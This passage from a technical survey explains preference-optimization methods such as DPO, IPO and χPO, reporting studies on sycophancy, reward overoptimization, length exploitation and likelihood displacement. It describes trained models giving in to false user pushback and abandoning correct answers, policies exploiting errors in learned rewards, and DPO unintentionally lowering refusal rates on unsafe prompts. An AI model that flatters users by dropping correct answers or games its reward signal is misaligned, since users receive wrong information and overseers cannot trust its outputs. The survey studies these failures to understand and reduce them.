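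They then trained 15 new versions of the model on the same delta-learning prompts with different pairs of teachers. How often the teachers gave in predicted how often the trained models did. If s_C is the rate for the teacher that wrote the chosen responses and s_R is the rate for the teacher that wrote the rejected ones, log(s_C/s_R) accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The larger Qwen teacher gave in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. When the larger teacher wrote the chosen responses, as in the original setup, the trained model gave in at least 35% of the time. When the teachers swapped roles, it gave in only 0.6% of the time.

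Swapping the teachers reduced the model's accuracy on the full set of questions from 58% to 39%, so it is not a practical cure. Accuracy fell partly because the model picked up a long-winded style and ran out of space before giving an answer. A pair of OLMo 2 models is a cleaner test of whether size alone explains the pattern, because its smaller model is the more sycophantic teacher. The trained model gave in 17.9% of the time when the smaller teacher wrote the chosen responses and 11.9% of the time when the larger one did.

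The mathematics of DPO helps to explain how a model can become more sycophantic than either teacher. Suppose someone sees two responses, y and y′, and knows that each teacher wrote one of them. Writing p_C and p_R for the probabilities that the two teachers give a response, the odds that y is the chosen one are

[p_C(y) / p_R(y)] / [p_C(y′) / p_R(y′)]

This preference probability has the Bradley–Terry form with a reward of log(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), where p_C and p_R are the strong and weak teachers' response probabilities. DPO's optimal policy therefore multiplies each reference probability by (p_C/p_R)^(1/β). A response that the strong teacher gives rarely, but far more often than the weak one, gets a large boost. Imitating the strong teacher would only move the policy toward that teacher's response probabilities.

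However, the formula treats each prompt separately, and OLMo 3's preference data contain almost no prompts like the ones in the test. Only 4% of the pairs contain multi-turn conversations. Blank and colleagues found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and none showed the model abandoning a right answer. They also had another language model judge how far each response agreed with the user's stated view. Chosen and rejected responses agreed about equally often. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

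Shapira and colleagues' condition implies that such data should make a model less sycophantic. The increase must come from generalization: as the model learns to resemble the strong teacher on ordinary prompts, its response to pushback also changes. A theory limited to one prompt at a time can't predict this.

### Other losses and other teachers

The problem isn't specific to DPO's loss. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT version of OLMo 3 on the same preference data with six other methods, including two versions of anchored preference optimization (APO), a relative of DPO. They also tried training the model to imitate the chosen responses.

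| Training after SFT | Gave in to pushback | Second replies with no recognizable answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 2% |
| Imitating chosen responses | 21.3% | 0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 11% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 14% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 49% |

Imitation produced less than half of DPO's increase, which suggests that much of DPO's increase comes from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. The table isn't a fair ranking of the methods because their settings differed. ORPO's learning rate, for example, was eight times DPO's. The results for IPO and APO-Down are also less reliable because so many replies had no recognizable answer. For IPO, Blank and colleagues cite a different method with the same initials, so it's unclear whether they tested the loss that Azar and colleagues introduced,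 which has a finite target.

They didn't train an explicit reward model on these pairs. In theory, such a model would learn the same log ratio between the teachers because it minimizes the same loss, so the experiment gives no reason to expect RLHF to do better with this data.

Changing the teachers made more difference than changing the loss. Tülu 3 8B, an earlier open model from the same institute, was also trained with DPO, but all of its pairs came from a larger pool of models, with GPT as the judge. Its rate of giving in fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen teachers, the rate rose to 27.0% instead. Training OLMo 3 on only the GPT-judged pairs gave a rate of 21.1%, well below its rate with delta learning.

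Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain why a single pair of teachers causes trouble. Suppose the strong teacher uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the weak one in 30%. Someone who always guesses that the response with bullet points is the chosen one, and tosses a coin when both or neither have them, will be right 75% of the time. In general, the accuracy of such a guess is

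1/2 + |p_C − p_R| / 2

where p_C and p_R are now the rates at which the two teachers show the trait. With a fixed pair of teachers, more data doesn't reduce this accuracy. With many teachers and a judge who looks only at quality, the difference averages out, unless better models also tend to have the trait. Sycophancy may be such a trait, because larger models are often more sycophantic. That could explain why GPT-judged pairs still raised OLMo 3's rate.

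Curci and colleagues also found that the traits of a single pair of teacher models can reduce the benefit of training. With preference pairs from many models, a small OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. With single pairs of teachers, its average score barely changed. Adding more teachers helped most of the models they tried, even without a judge. They didn't measure sycophancy, so their results support the explanation of how traits pass to a model but don't confirm that sycophancy passes this way.

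Removing the worst examples doesn't solve the problem either. Blank and colleagues used a method that finds the pairs whose internal representations best match the change DPO makes to the model. Filtering out 30,000 pairs this way had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%, but filtering out up to 60,000 had little effect on sycophancy. Another method looked for the 25,000 pairs most likely to teach the model to give in. Under OLMo 3's usual settings, training on those pairs made the model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones.

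These failures could just mean that the tools can't recognize the relevant examples. Training on random subsets gives more direct evidence that the signal is spread throughout the data. The model gave in 14.3% of the time after training on 10,000 delta-learning pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. About 75,000 pairs were enough to match the official DPO version, so developers could discard more than 70% of the whole dataset and the model would still give in as often. Blank and colleagues recommend using teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, which a large pool makes more likely.

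### Sycophancy before preference training

An increase during DPO doesn't show that most sycophancy comes from DPO. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through training: OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters whose developers used APO. They used three tests:

- The factual test, SycEval, argues for a wrong answer to a mathematical or medical question. The score is the share of correct answers that become wrong.
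- The opinion test describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks for the model's view. A score of 50% is neutral.
- The social test, ELEPHANT, uses requests for advice and accounts of personal conflicts. It measures how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

The table shows each model's score after SFT and then after preference training.

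| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Social | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

After SFT, every sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its value after preference training. Preference training raised four of the nine scores, by an average of 4.2 points, and Yang and colleagues conclude that it plays a secondary role. During RLVR, which followed preference training, OLMo 3's opinion sycophancy score rose by another 11.7 points, more than in any other stage.

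OLMo 3 is the only model whose scores rose on all three tests, which fits the evidence on delta learning. SmolLM3 fits that evidence less well, because none of its scores rose even though one of its two preference datasets, judging by the dataset's name, also pairs the 32-billion- and 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen models. But that dataset was for the model's reasoning mode, which Yang and colleagues turned off for the factual test.

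The two studies seem to disagree most about OLMo 3 under factual pushback. Blank and colleagues found that DPO more than doubled its rate of giving in, while Yang and colleagues found an increase of only 3.3 points. The objections in Blank and colleagues' main test named no alternative answer, but a second version used six objections that named a wrong one. SycEval's objections always named an alternative. The table compares all these results, with multiple-choice rows from Blank and colleagues and open-answer rows from SycEval.

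| Factual test | OLMo 3, SFT → DPO | Tülu 3, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no alternative named | 12.5% → 31.6% | 11.4% → 7.0% |
| Multiple choice, wrong answer named | 97.5% → 96.7% | 71.4% → 61.2% |
| Open answers, mathematics | 46.9% → 53.5% | 27.6% → 23.0% |
| Open answers, medicine | 86.7% → 82.2% | 79.6% → 69.9% |

The studies agree about Tülu 3, whose rate fell in every row. For OLMo 3, the rate rose where it had been low after SFT and fell slightly where it had been high. In the multiple-choice test, the SFT model almost always accepted a wrong answer named in an objection, so DPO had almost no room to raise the rate. A test with such objections can't detect the change that Blank and colleagues found.

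This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate on mathematics questions had plenty of room to rise and gained only 6.6 points. The tests differ in other ways too. Half of SycEval's arguments come before the question, so the model isn't responding to an objection to its own answer. Some include invented evidence or a fake citation. SycEval also lets the model write a long reply and work through the problem again, while the multiple-choice test requires a single letter. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

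The finding that SFT accounts for at least 92% of sycophancy depends on the test. On the multiple-choice test without a named alternative, OLMo 3's sycophancy rate after SFT was 40% of its rate after DPO.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates sycophantic answers from others, and measured how strongly each dataset activates it. On average, SFT and preference data activated it to a similar degree, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four datasets that activated it most strongly in each model were all SFT datasets.

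This evidence is weaker than the test scores. The direction seems to respond partly to tone and subject, since OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of mathematics problems about invented people, such as a skeptical beef farmer. Adding the direction to OLMo 3's activations also barely made its answers more sycophantic. DPO learns from the difference between chosen and rejected responses, which an average over the preference data does not capture. In all three models' preference data, the chosen responses scored higher on this measure than the rejected ones.

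Sycophancy found after SFT may still have come originally from preference training. Yang and colleagues point out that other language models wrote much of the SFT data, and many of those models had already gone through preference training. A model can pick up sycophancy by imitating such text. In an experiment by Blank and colleagues, training OLMo 3 to imitate only the chosen responses raised its sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 21.3%, although those responses contained no clear examples of giving in to pushback.

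## Overoptimization when the reward is inside the policy

In RLHF, overoptimization occurs when the policy exploits errors in the reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, but the policy it trains defines an implicit reward. Like an explicit reward, it is learned from a limited set of comparisons and can be wrong about responses that nobody compared.

### The rise and fall of quality

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether quality falls under offline methods too. They trained three sizes of the open language model Pythia (1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) to summarize Reddit posts. At each size they used DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC-HF, with seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 then judged how often a model's summary was better than the human-written one in the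 dataset.

With all three methods, the policy's win rate rose to a peak and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. In runs with a loose constraint, the win rate peaked after about 25% of the data. These models had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated training on the same examples can't explain the decline.

The smallest model moved much further from the reference policy than the larger ones did at the same settings, and its summaries began to worsen almost immediately. IPO generally kept the policy closer to the reference than DPO did. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no overoptimization with IPO, as one would expect from IPO's finite target.

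The results also fit the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, with the win rate in place of the gold score, and the error was half that of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. However, a quadratic function of d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well, and Gao and colleagues had found that form for best-of-n sampling. The experiment therefore shows that quality rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows, but it does not show that offline methods follow the same law as reinforcement learning.

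These models are small by current standards, but the problem also occurs in more capable ones. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The trained models' win rates against the starting models rose during the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply.

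### Responses outside the data

In RLHF, the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors because the reward model scores new responses that the policy generates during training. Basic offline methods never score new responses, so their policies can't learn to exploit errors this way. Rafailov and colleagues propose that these methods overoptimize because the comparisons in the training data don't determine how the policy should treat responses outside that data.

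Suppose the dataset contains two comparisons of responses A and B, and each response wins once. The reference policy gives A and B 49% of the time each, and gives a third response, C, which is not in the dataset, the other 2%. DPO's loss is lowest when A and B have the same implicit reward. The reference policy meets this condition, but so does a policy that gives A and B 1% of the time each and C 98% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues proved that infinitely many policies can reach the same minimum in cases like this, and some of them give most of their probability to responses outside the data.

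RLHF's reward model has no evidence about C either. If it mistakenly scores C one point above A and B, RLHF's optimal policy gives C about 5% of the time at β = 1, but 99.8% of the time at β = 0.1. The KL penalty therefore limits the damage only if the error is small compared with β. But the penalty does apply to C, because it covers every response the policy produces, whereas DPO's loss depends only on A and B. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that both DPO and IPO can fail when the dataset covers only some of the possible responses.

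Bad policies can minimize the loss, but training may not reach them. To test whether it does, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network to choose among three actions at each step, using a single comparison between two sequences of actions as data. They first trained it to imitate the preferred sequence, then applied DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF separately. All three offline methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data.

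IPO overoptimized less than DPO on summaries, although it leaves just as much undetermined. A policy can drift because the evidence doesn't cover other responses, but the loss also affects how far it drifts.

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, studied the shape of the loss by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model on the same summarization task. Quality peaked after about 2,000 steps with both DPO's loss and IPO's squared loss, then collapsed with DPO's but stayed fairly stable with IPO's.

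Their explanation is that DPO's loss becomes almost flat once the implicit reward difference is large, so policies with very different probabilities can have nearly the same loss. IPO's squared loss instead rises steeply once the difference passes its target. By the end of training, the gap between the two log ratios averaged about 73 with DPO and 5 with IPO.

Agarwal and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a policy with a low loss can be from the best one. The limit is tighter when the loss curves more strongly and when the data cover the best policy's responses well. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't prove that the flat loss caused the collapse. It also assumes that a single policy can minimize the expected loss on every pair at once. Stability also doesn't guarantee quality, since IPO scored below DPO in the tests by Meng and colleagues described earlier.

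### Length as a shortcut

A policy may extend a pattern in the data far beyond the range in which people judged it, and length is the clearest example. Suppose people choose the longer of two responses 55% of the time when it is 20 tokens longer. The log-odds are then 0.2, so a reward of 0.01 per token would fit the labels.

At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for this reward multiplies a response's probability by e^0.1, or about 1.11, for every extra token. If the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with an average of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 30, the new average is 290 tokens, longer than 99.9% of the reference policy's responses. A slight preference within the data has moved the policy to lengths at which people judged almost no responses. RLHF would have the same optimal policy if its reward model learned the same rule, so removing the reward model doesn't remove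 this shortcut.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports strong length exploitation by DPO on two standard datasets, across a range of settings, and links it to responses outside the training data. The proposed remedy is a length penalty. If RLHF's objective subtracts α from the reward for every token, the derivation of DPO leads to this loss, where |y| is the number of tokens in a response:

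loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|))

When the chosen response is longer, the last term accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from that pair. In the example, α = 0.01 would account for the whole preference, and the average length would stay at 200 tokens. In the experiments, the penalty raised length-corrected win rates by as much as 15% to 20%.

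Rafailov and colleagues then tested whether a length penalty also prevents overoptimization by comparing ordinary DPO with a penalized version on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The penalty changed the relation between win rate and KL divergence, but the win rate still rose and then fell, and overoptimization may have worsened. The penalized model did better after correction for length, but worse than ordinary DPO when both stayed close to the reference policy. Length is only one of the features that a policy can exaggerate, and correcting for it does not prevent the policy from exaggerating others.

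Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well a response's length predicted its log ratio in text the trained models wrote. Length explained more of the variation in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more when the policy had to stay close to the reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to change, relies more on simple features.

The loss itself may also favor length, because a response's log ratio is a sum over its tokens. If every token becomes 1% more likely, the sum rises by about 1 for a response of 100 tokens and by about 3 for one of 300. Longer responses can therefore have more influence on training. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length and proposes a modified likelihood to correct this. The correction made outputs 10% to 40% shorter and improved performance.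 SimPO addresses the same imbalance more simply, by using the average log probability per token.

### How well an implicit reward judges responses

Length exploitation raises the wider question of how well an implicit reward ranks responses that differ from its training examples. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit and explicit reward models that started from the same language models, used the same data and loss, and differed only in how they computed the reward. An explicit reward model calculates its score from a hidden representation, the network's internal list of numbers encoding the prompt and the whole response, while an implicit reward depends on the probability of each token.

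In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that asked a language model whether it agreed with a statement. Four hand-written responses that agreed were labeled as chosen, and four that disagreed as rejected. After training, both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, even for new prompts. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly, far fewer than the 50% expected from guessing.

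When the reward is inside the policy, different words compete for probability at the same place in a response. If a chosen response begins with "Yes", making that word more likely takes probability away from other possible first words, including "Absolutely", although both express agreement. A reworded version of the chosen response can therefore lose reward. An explicit reward model doesn't have this competition. If its hidden representations of the two answers are similar, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

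Razin and colleagues proved a version of this result for single-token responses, assuming that the hidden representations stay fixed during training. The implicit reward then does no better than chance on tokens that don't appear in the training responses, however good the representations are. An explicit reward model can rank those tokens correctly if the representations group similar meanings together.

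They also tested six language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on real preference data. The table shows the average share of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same responses, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
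| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models did better on new wording, but implicit rewards did better on mathematics and code when training used general chat. When training used mathematics, both kinds were close to chance on chat and code. The theory doesn't explain why implicit rewards sometimes do better in a new domain, and Razin and colleagues leave this question open.

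Another possible explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards is that writing a correct answer is often harder than checking one. A policy trained with DPO both writes and ranks responses, so it might have to learn the harder task before it could do the easier one. Razin and colleagues tested this idea with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such a route can be very hard to find but is easy to check.

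They trained Pythia 1B on pairs in which the chosen response was a valid route and the rejected one wasn't. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. Although the trained policy had learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones, it never wrote a correct route, even for the networks in its training data.

This is possible because a response can have a high implicit reward and still be very unlikely. If the reference policy produced a correct route once in 10³⁰ attempts, making only correct routes 22,000 times as likely would put their implicit reward one point above that of other routes at β = 0.1. The new policy would still produce a correct route less than once in 10²⁵ attempts. The experiment shows that the need to generate correct answers doesn't explain poor ranking in general, but the difficulty of generating answers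 could still make DPO's policies worse than RLHF's.

Even on ordinary tasks, a model that ranks responses well may not write good ones. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization experiments, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC-HF. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models were better at both ranking and writing. Among IPO models of the same size, the relation disappeared. Training loss didn't predict quality any better.

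Ranking tests and DPO's loss both compare only two existing responses at a time, so they can miss changes in everything else the policy might write. Developers therefore can't rely on either to decide when to stop training. Barla and colleagues found that the version of a DPO model with the lowest loss on held-out pairs didn't write the best answers. To find the version that does, developers have to generate new responses and judge them, even if the training method uses no fresh samples.

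### A penalty that grows faster

One way to reduce overoptimization is to discourage the policy from favoring responses that the data barely cover. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this. It averages the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which grows slowly and reaches only about 7 when a response becomes 1,000 times as likely.

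Chi-squared preference optimization adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. Up to a constant and a scale factor, this divergence is the average ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so a response that the new policy makes 1,000 times as likely counts as about 7 under KL but 1,000 under chi-squared. If the comparisons come from the reference policy, the expected error in the learned reward differences on the new policy's responses grows at most with the square root of the average ratio. An average of 100 therefore allows errors about ten times as large as those on the reference policy's own responses.

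Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one function in DPO's loss. It replaces log z with z + log z, where z is π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The z term comes from the chi-squared penalty and the log z term from the KL penalty. They keep the KL term because, with the chi-squared penalty alone, the optimal policy can give some responses zero probability, and DPO's derivation doesn't work in that case. They also limit the size of the implicit reward difference.

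Suppose the learned reward scores one response a point above all the others, the reference policy gives that response once in 100,000 attempts, and β is 0.1. DPO's optimal policy gives it 18% of the time. Under χPO, it becomes only about nine times as likely, still less than once in 10,000 attempts. The smaller increase prevents a serious mistake if the learned reward is wrong, but gives up most of the possible gain if the reward is right.

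Huang and colleagues give an example in which the data can fail to distinguish a good response from a bad one. There are two rare responses, one excellent and one worthless, and the learner is given only that one of them is excellent, not which. With ten comparisons, there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the dataset. The learned reward may then favor the worthless one. The table shows the optimal policies in that case at β = 0.1.

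| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% | 72% |
| Common and worthless | 40% | 0 | 0 | Under 0.1% | 2% |
| Rare and excellent | 5% | 1 | 0 | Under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Rare and worthless | 5% | 0 | 1 | 94% | 26% |

The reference policy has an average true reward of 0.30. DPO lowers it to 0.03, while χPO raises it to 0.36. A higher β would prevent most of this damage, but even with the best β, DPO reaches only about 0.34. As the dataset grows and the rare responses become rarer, both methods can get closer to 0.5, the reward for always giving the decent response, but χPO does so much faster.

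Huang and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a suitable β, χPO can do nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. DPO has no such guarantee, because it may need data that cover every policy it could learn, including bad ones. The guarantee for χPO has several conditions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The responses in the dataset come from the reference policy.
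- The language model can express the best policy under the combined penalty.
- The implicit reward differences stay within a known limit.

The first condition matters because people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Huang and colleagues proved that no method can offer the same kind of guarantee if preferences can take any form. Choosing the best β also requires knowing how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, which developers usually don't know.

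They tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each method's summaries to a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

DPO and χPO did about equally well with the usual DPO settings (first row). χPO did better when training went on too long or β was too low. It still lost quality after four passes at β = 0.05, so it reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Comparing the methods at the same β also favors χPO, because its extra term makes the constraint stronger. The clearest practical benefit of χPO in this experiment is that poorly chosen settings do less harm.

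### When the data come from other models

The guarantee for χPO requires the responses in the dataset to come from the reference policy, but developers often use responses from other models. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4. A developer can't calculate how likely GPT-4 was to give each response, so the ratio in χPO no longer measures how well the data cover that response.

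Barla and colleagues designed pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO) for this situation. It splits the dataset into separate parts and trains a policy on each, using a slightly more cautious version of DPO's loss. It then favors responses that have high probability under all the policies. An accident in one part of the data can make a response more probable under the policy trained on that part, but is unlikely to make it probable under every policy.

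In its simplest form, the method gives each response the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, and another gives them 50%, 45% and 5%. The lowest values are 50%, 20% and 5%, which become about 67%, 27% and 7% after rescaling. The third response stays rare because only one policy gives it a substantial probability. The full method also adjusts each policy's scores to make them comparable.

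PEPO has a guarantee similar to χPO's without requiring developers to know where the responses came from. But the proof covers only the case where developers can list every prompt and response and adjust each probability separately. It still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and the data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. Even for responses of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the theorem would require more than 1,500 policies. The experiments achieved good results with two or three policies, so the theorem can't directly explain their success.

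In those experiments, DPO's win rate rose and then fell, while PEPO's levelled off. The table lists each method's best win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback. The last method adds a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO's loss.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with fine-tuning term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
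| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's advantage fits the theory, since χPO loses its guarantee on this dataset. In a separate simulation, the gap narrowed when the responses came from the reference policy. Adding policies to the ensemble didn't always help, because each one then had less data to learn from. With the two 7-billion-parameter models, results got worse with more than two policies.

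PEPO also makes the trained model harder to use. To sample exactly from the combined policy, a developer draws a response from one member and accepts or rejects it according to how likely the other members consider it, which can take many attempts if the members disagree. In their main experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that combines the probabilities token by token, but it still generates text more slowly than a single DPO model. Because PEPO produces a group of models instead of one, it works only as the last stage of training. It is an open question whether a method like DPO can have such a guarantee for real language models when the source of the data is unknown.

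## Why chosen responses can become less likely

DPO can lower its loss while making the chosen responses in its own training data less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement. It can happen because DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. If training cuts the chosen response's probability to a tenth and the rejected one's to a thousandth, the loss falls as much as if the chosen response had become 100 times as likely and the rejected one had stayed the same. The probability that both responses lose goes to responses that nobody compared.

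### An example with three tokens

To predict the next token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Each token has its own list, the output vector. The model scores a token by multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding the results, which gives their inner product. It then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities that add up to 1.

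Suppose a user asks, "Is it OK to drive after a few drinks?" and the model can answer No, Never or Yes. The answers' output vectors are (2, 0), (2, −1) and (0, 2). With a hidden state of (1, 0), their scores are 2, 2 and 0. A labeler prefers No to Never, so DPO moves the hidden state along No's vector minus Never's, which is (0, 1). Each unit of movement leaves No's score unchanged, lowers Never's by 1 and raises Yes's by 2.

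| Hidden state | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 47% | 47% | 6% | 0.69 |
| (1, 0.4) | 51% | 34% | 15% | 0.67 |
| (1, 1) | 42% | 16% | 42% | 0.64 |
| (1, 2) | 12% | 2% | 87% | 0.60 |

The loss falls at every step because the ratio of No's probability to Never's keeps growing. No's probability itself rises a little at first, then drops as probability shifts to Yes. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the same pattern in a DPO experiment, where the chosen response's probability rose slowly before declining, while the rejected one's fell throughout.

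A better solution exists. At a hidden state of (4, 2), the loss is also 0.60, but No has a probability of 87% and Yes only 2%. The policy can therefore express the preference, unlike the limited policies discussed earlier that reversed one. But DPO's loss is the same for both solutions, and its update never changes the first coordinate, because No and Never have the same first entry. (In a real model, the output vectors change during training too.)

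### Experiments with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues found this effect in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and briefly fine-tuned each model to give the preferred one-token answer. They then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the chosen token's probability before DPO and after its largest drop, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

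| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Variants of No; Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Variants of No; Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Variants of Yes |
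| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Variants of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |

The variants differ only in capitalization or a leading space, so a shift toward them is harmless. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when probability moves to much worse responses. In these experiments, the catastrophic cases occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. Subtracting one of two similar vectors from the other removes much of what they share, such as the negation in No and Never, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

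Displacement can occur without conflicts between training examples, responses with many tokens, or SFT on the chosen responses, the causes proposed in earlier explanations. The experiments used one prompt and one-token answers, and displacement also occurred in models that had not undergone SFT.

### The CHES score

In longer responses, the hidden state at each position matters as well. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the chosen response's tokens, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

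CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

The first term is the inner product of the two sums, and it reflects how far lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's. The second is the inner product of H⁺ with itself, and it reflects how far the upward push on the chosen response counteracts this. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. If H⁺ is (3, 1), a similar rejected response with H⁻ = (3, 0) scores 9 − 10 = −1, and a less similar one with H⁻ = (0, 3) scores 3 − 10 = −7.

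The score simplifies a theorem in which each pair of positions has its own coefficient. These coefficients were mostly positive in the models tested, so the score sets them all to 1. The theorem also assumes that training can adjust hidden states freely, although in a real network they all depend on shared parameters.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two preference datasets, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, chosen responses lost more probability in the groups with higher scores in every model, and those in the lowest-scoring groups became more likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that separate the responses and the similarity of their final hidden states, did not predict displacement. A long rejected response tends to raise the score, because hidden states of different responses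 nearly always have a positive inner product, so they used a version that corrects for length when filtering data.

### The refusal experiment

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. For each prompt in the SORRY-Bench collection, they sampled two responses from each model and used a judge model to classify each response as a refusal or not. They labelled refusals as preferable and used a reward model to break ties.

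After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain this, because the researchers trained the models only to refuse.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the model was mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another. As with the preference for No over Never, training moved probability to the opposite answer. Training only on pairs of refusals had the same effect, as did training only on pairs of harmful responses. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices were not the cause.

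One remedy is to remove pairs with high scores. Another is to add an imitation term to the loss, −λ log π(y⁺|x), which grows as the chosen response becomes less likely. Meta used such a term for Llama 3.1. In the three-token example with λ = 1, the term is 2.14 at the hidden state (1, 2) and 0.14 at (4, 2), so it favors the better of the two solutions, which have the same DPO loss.

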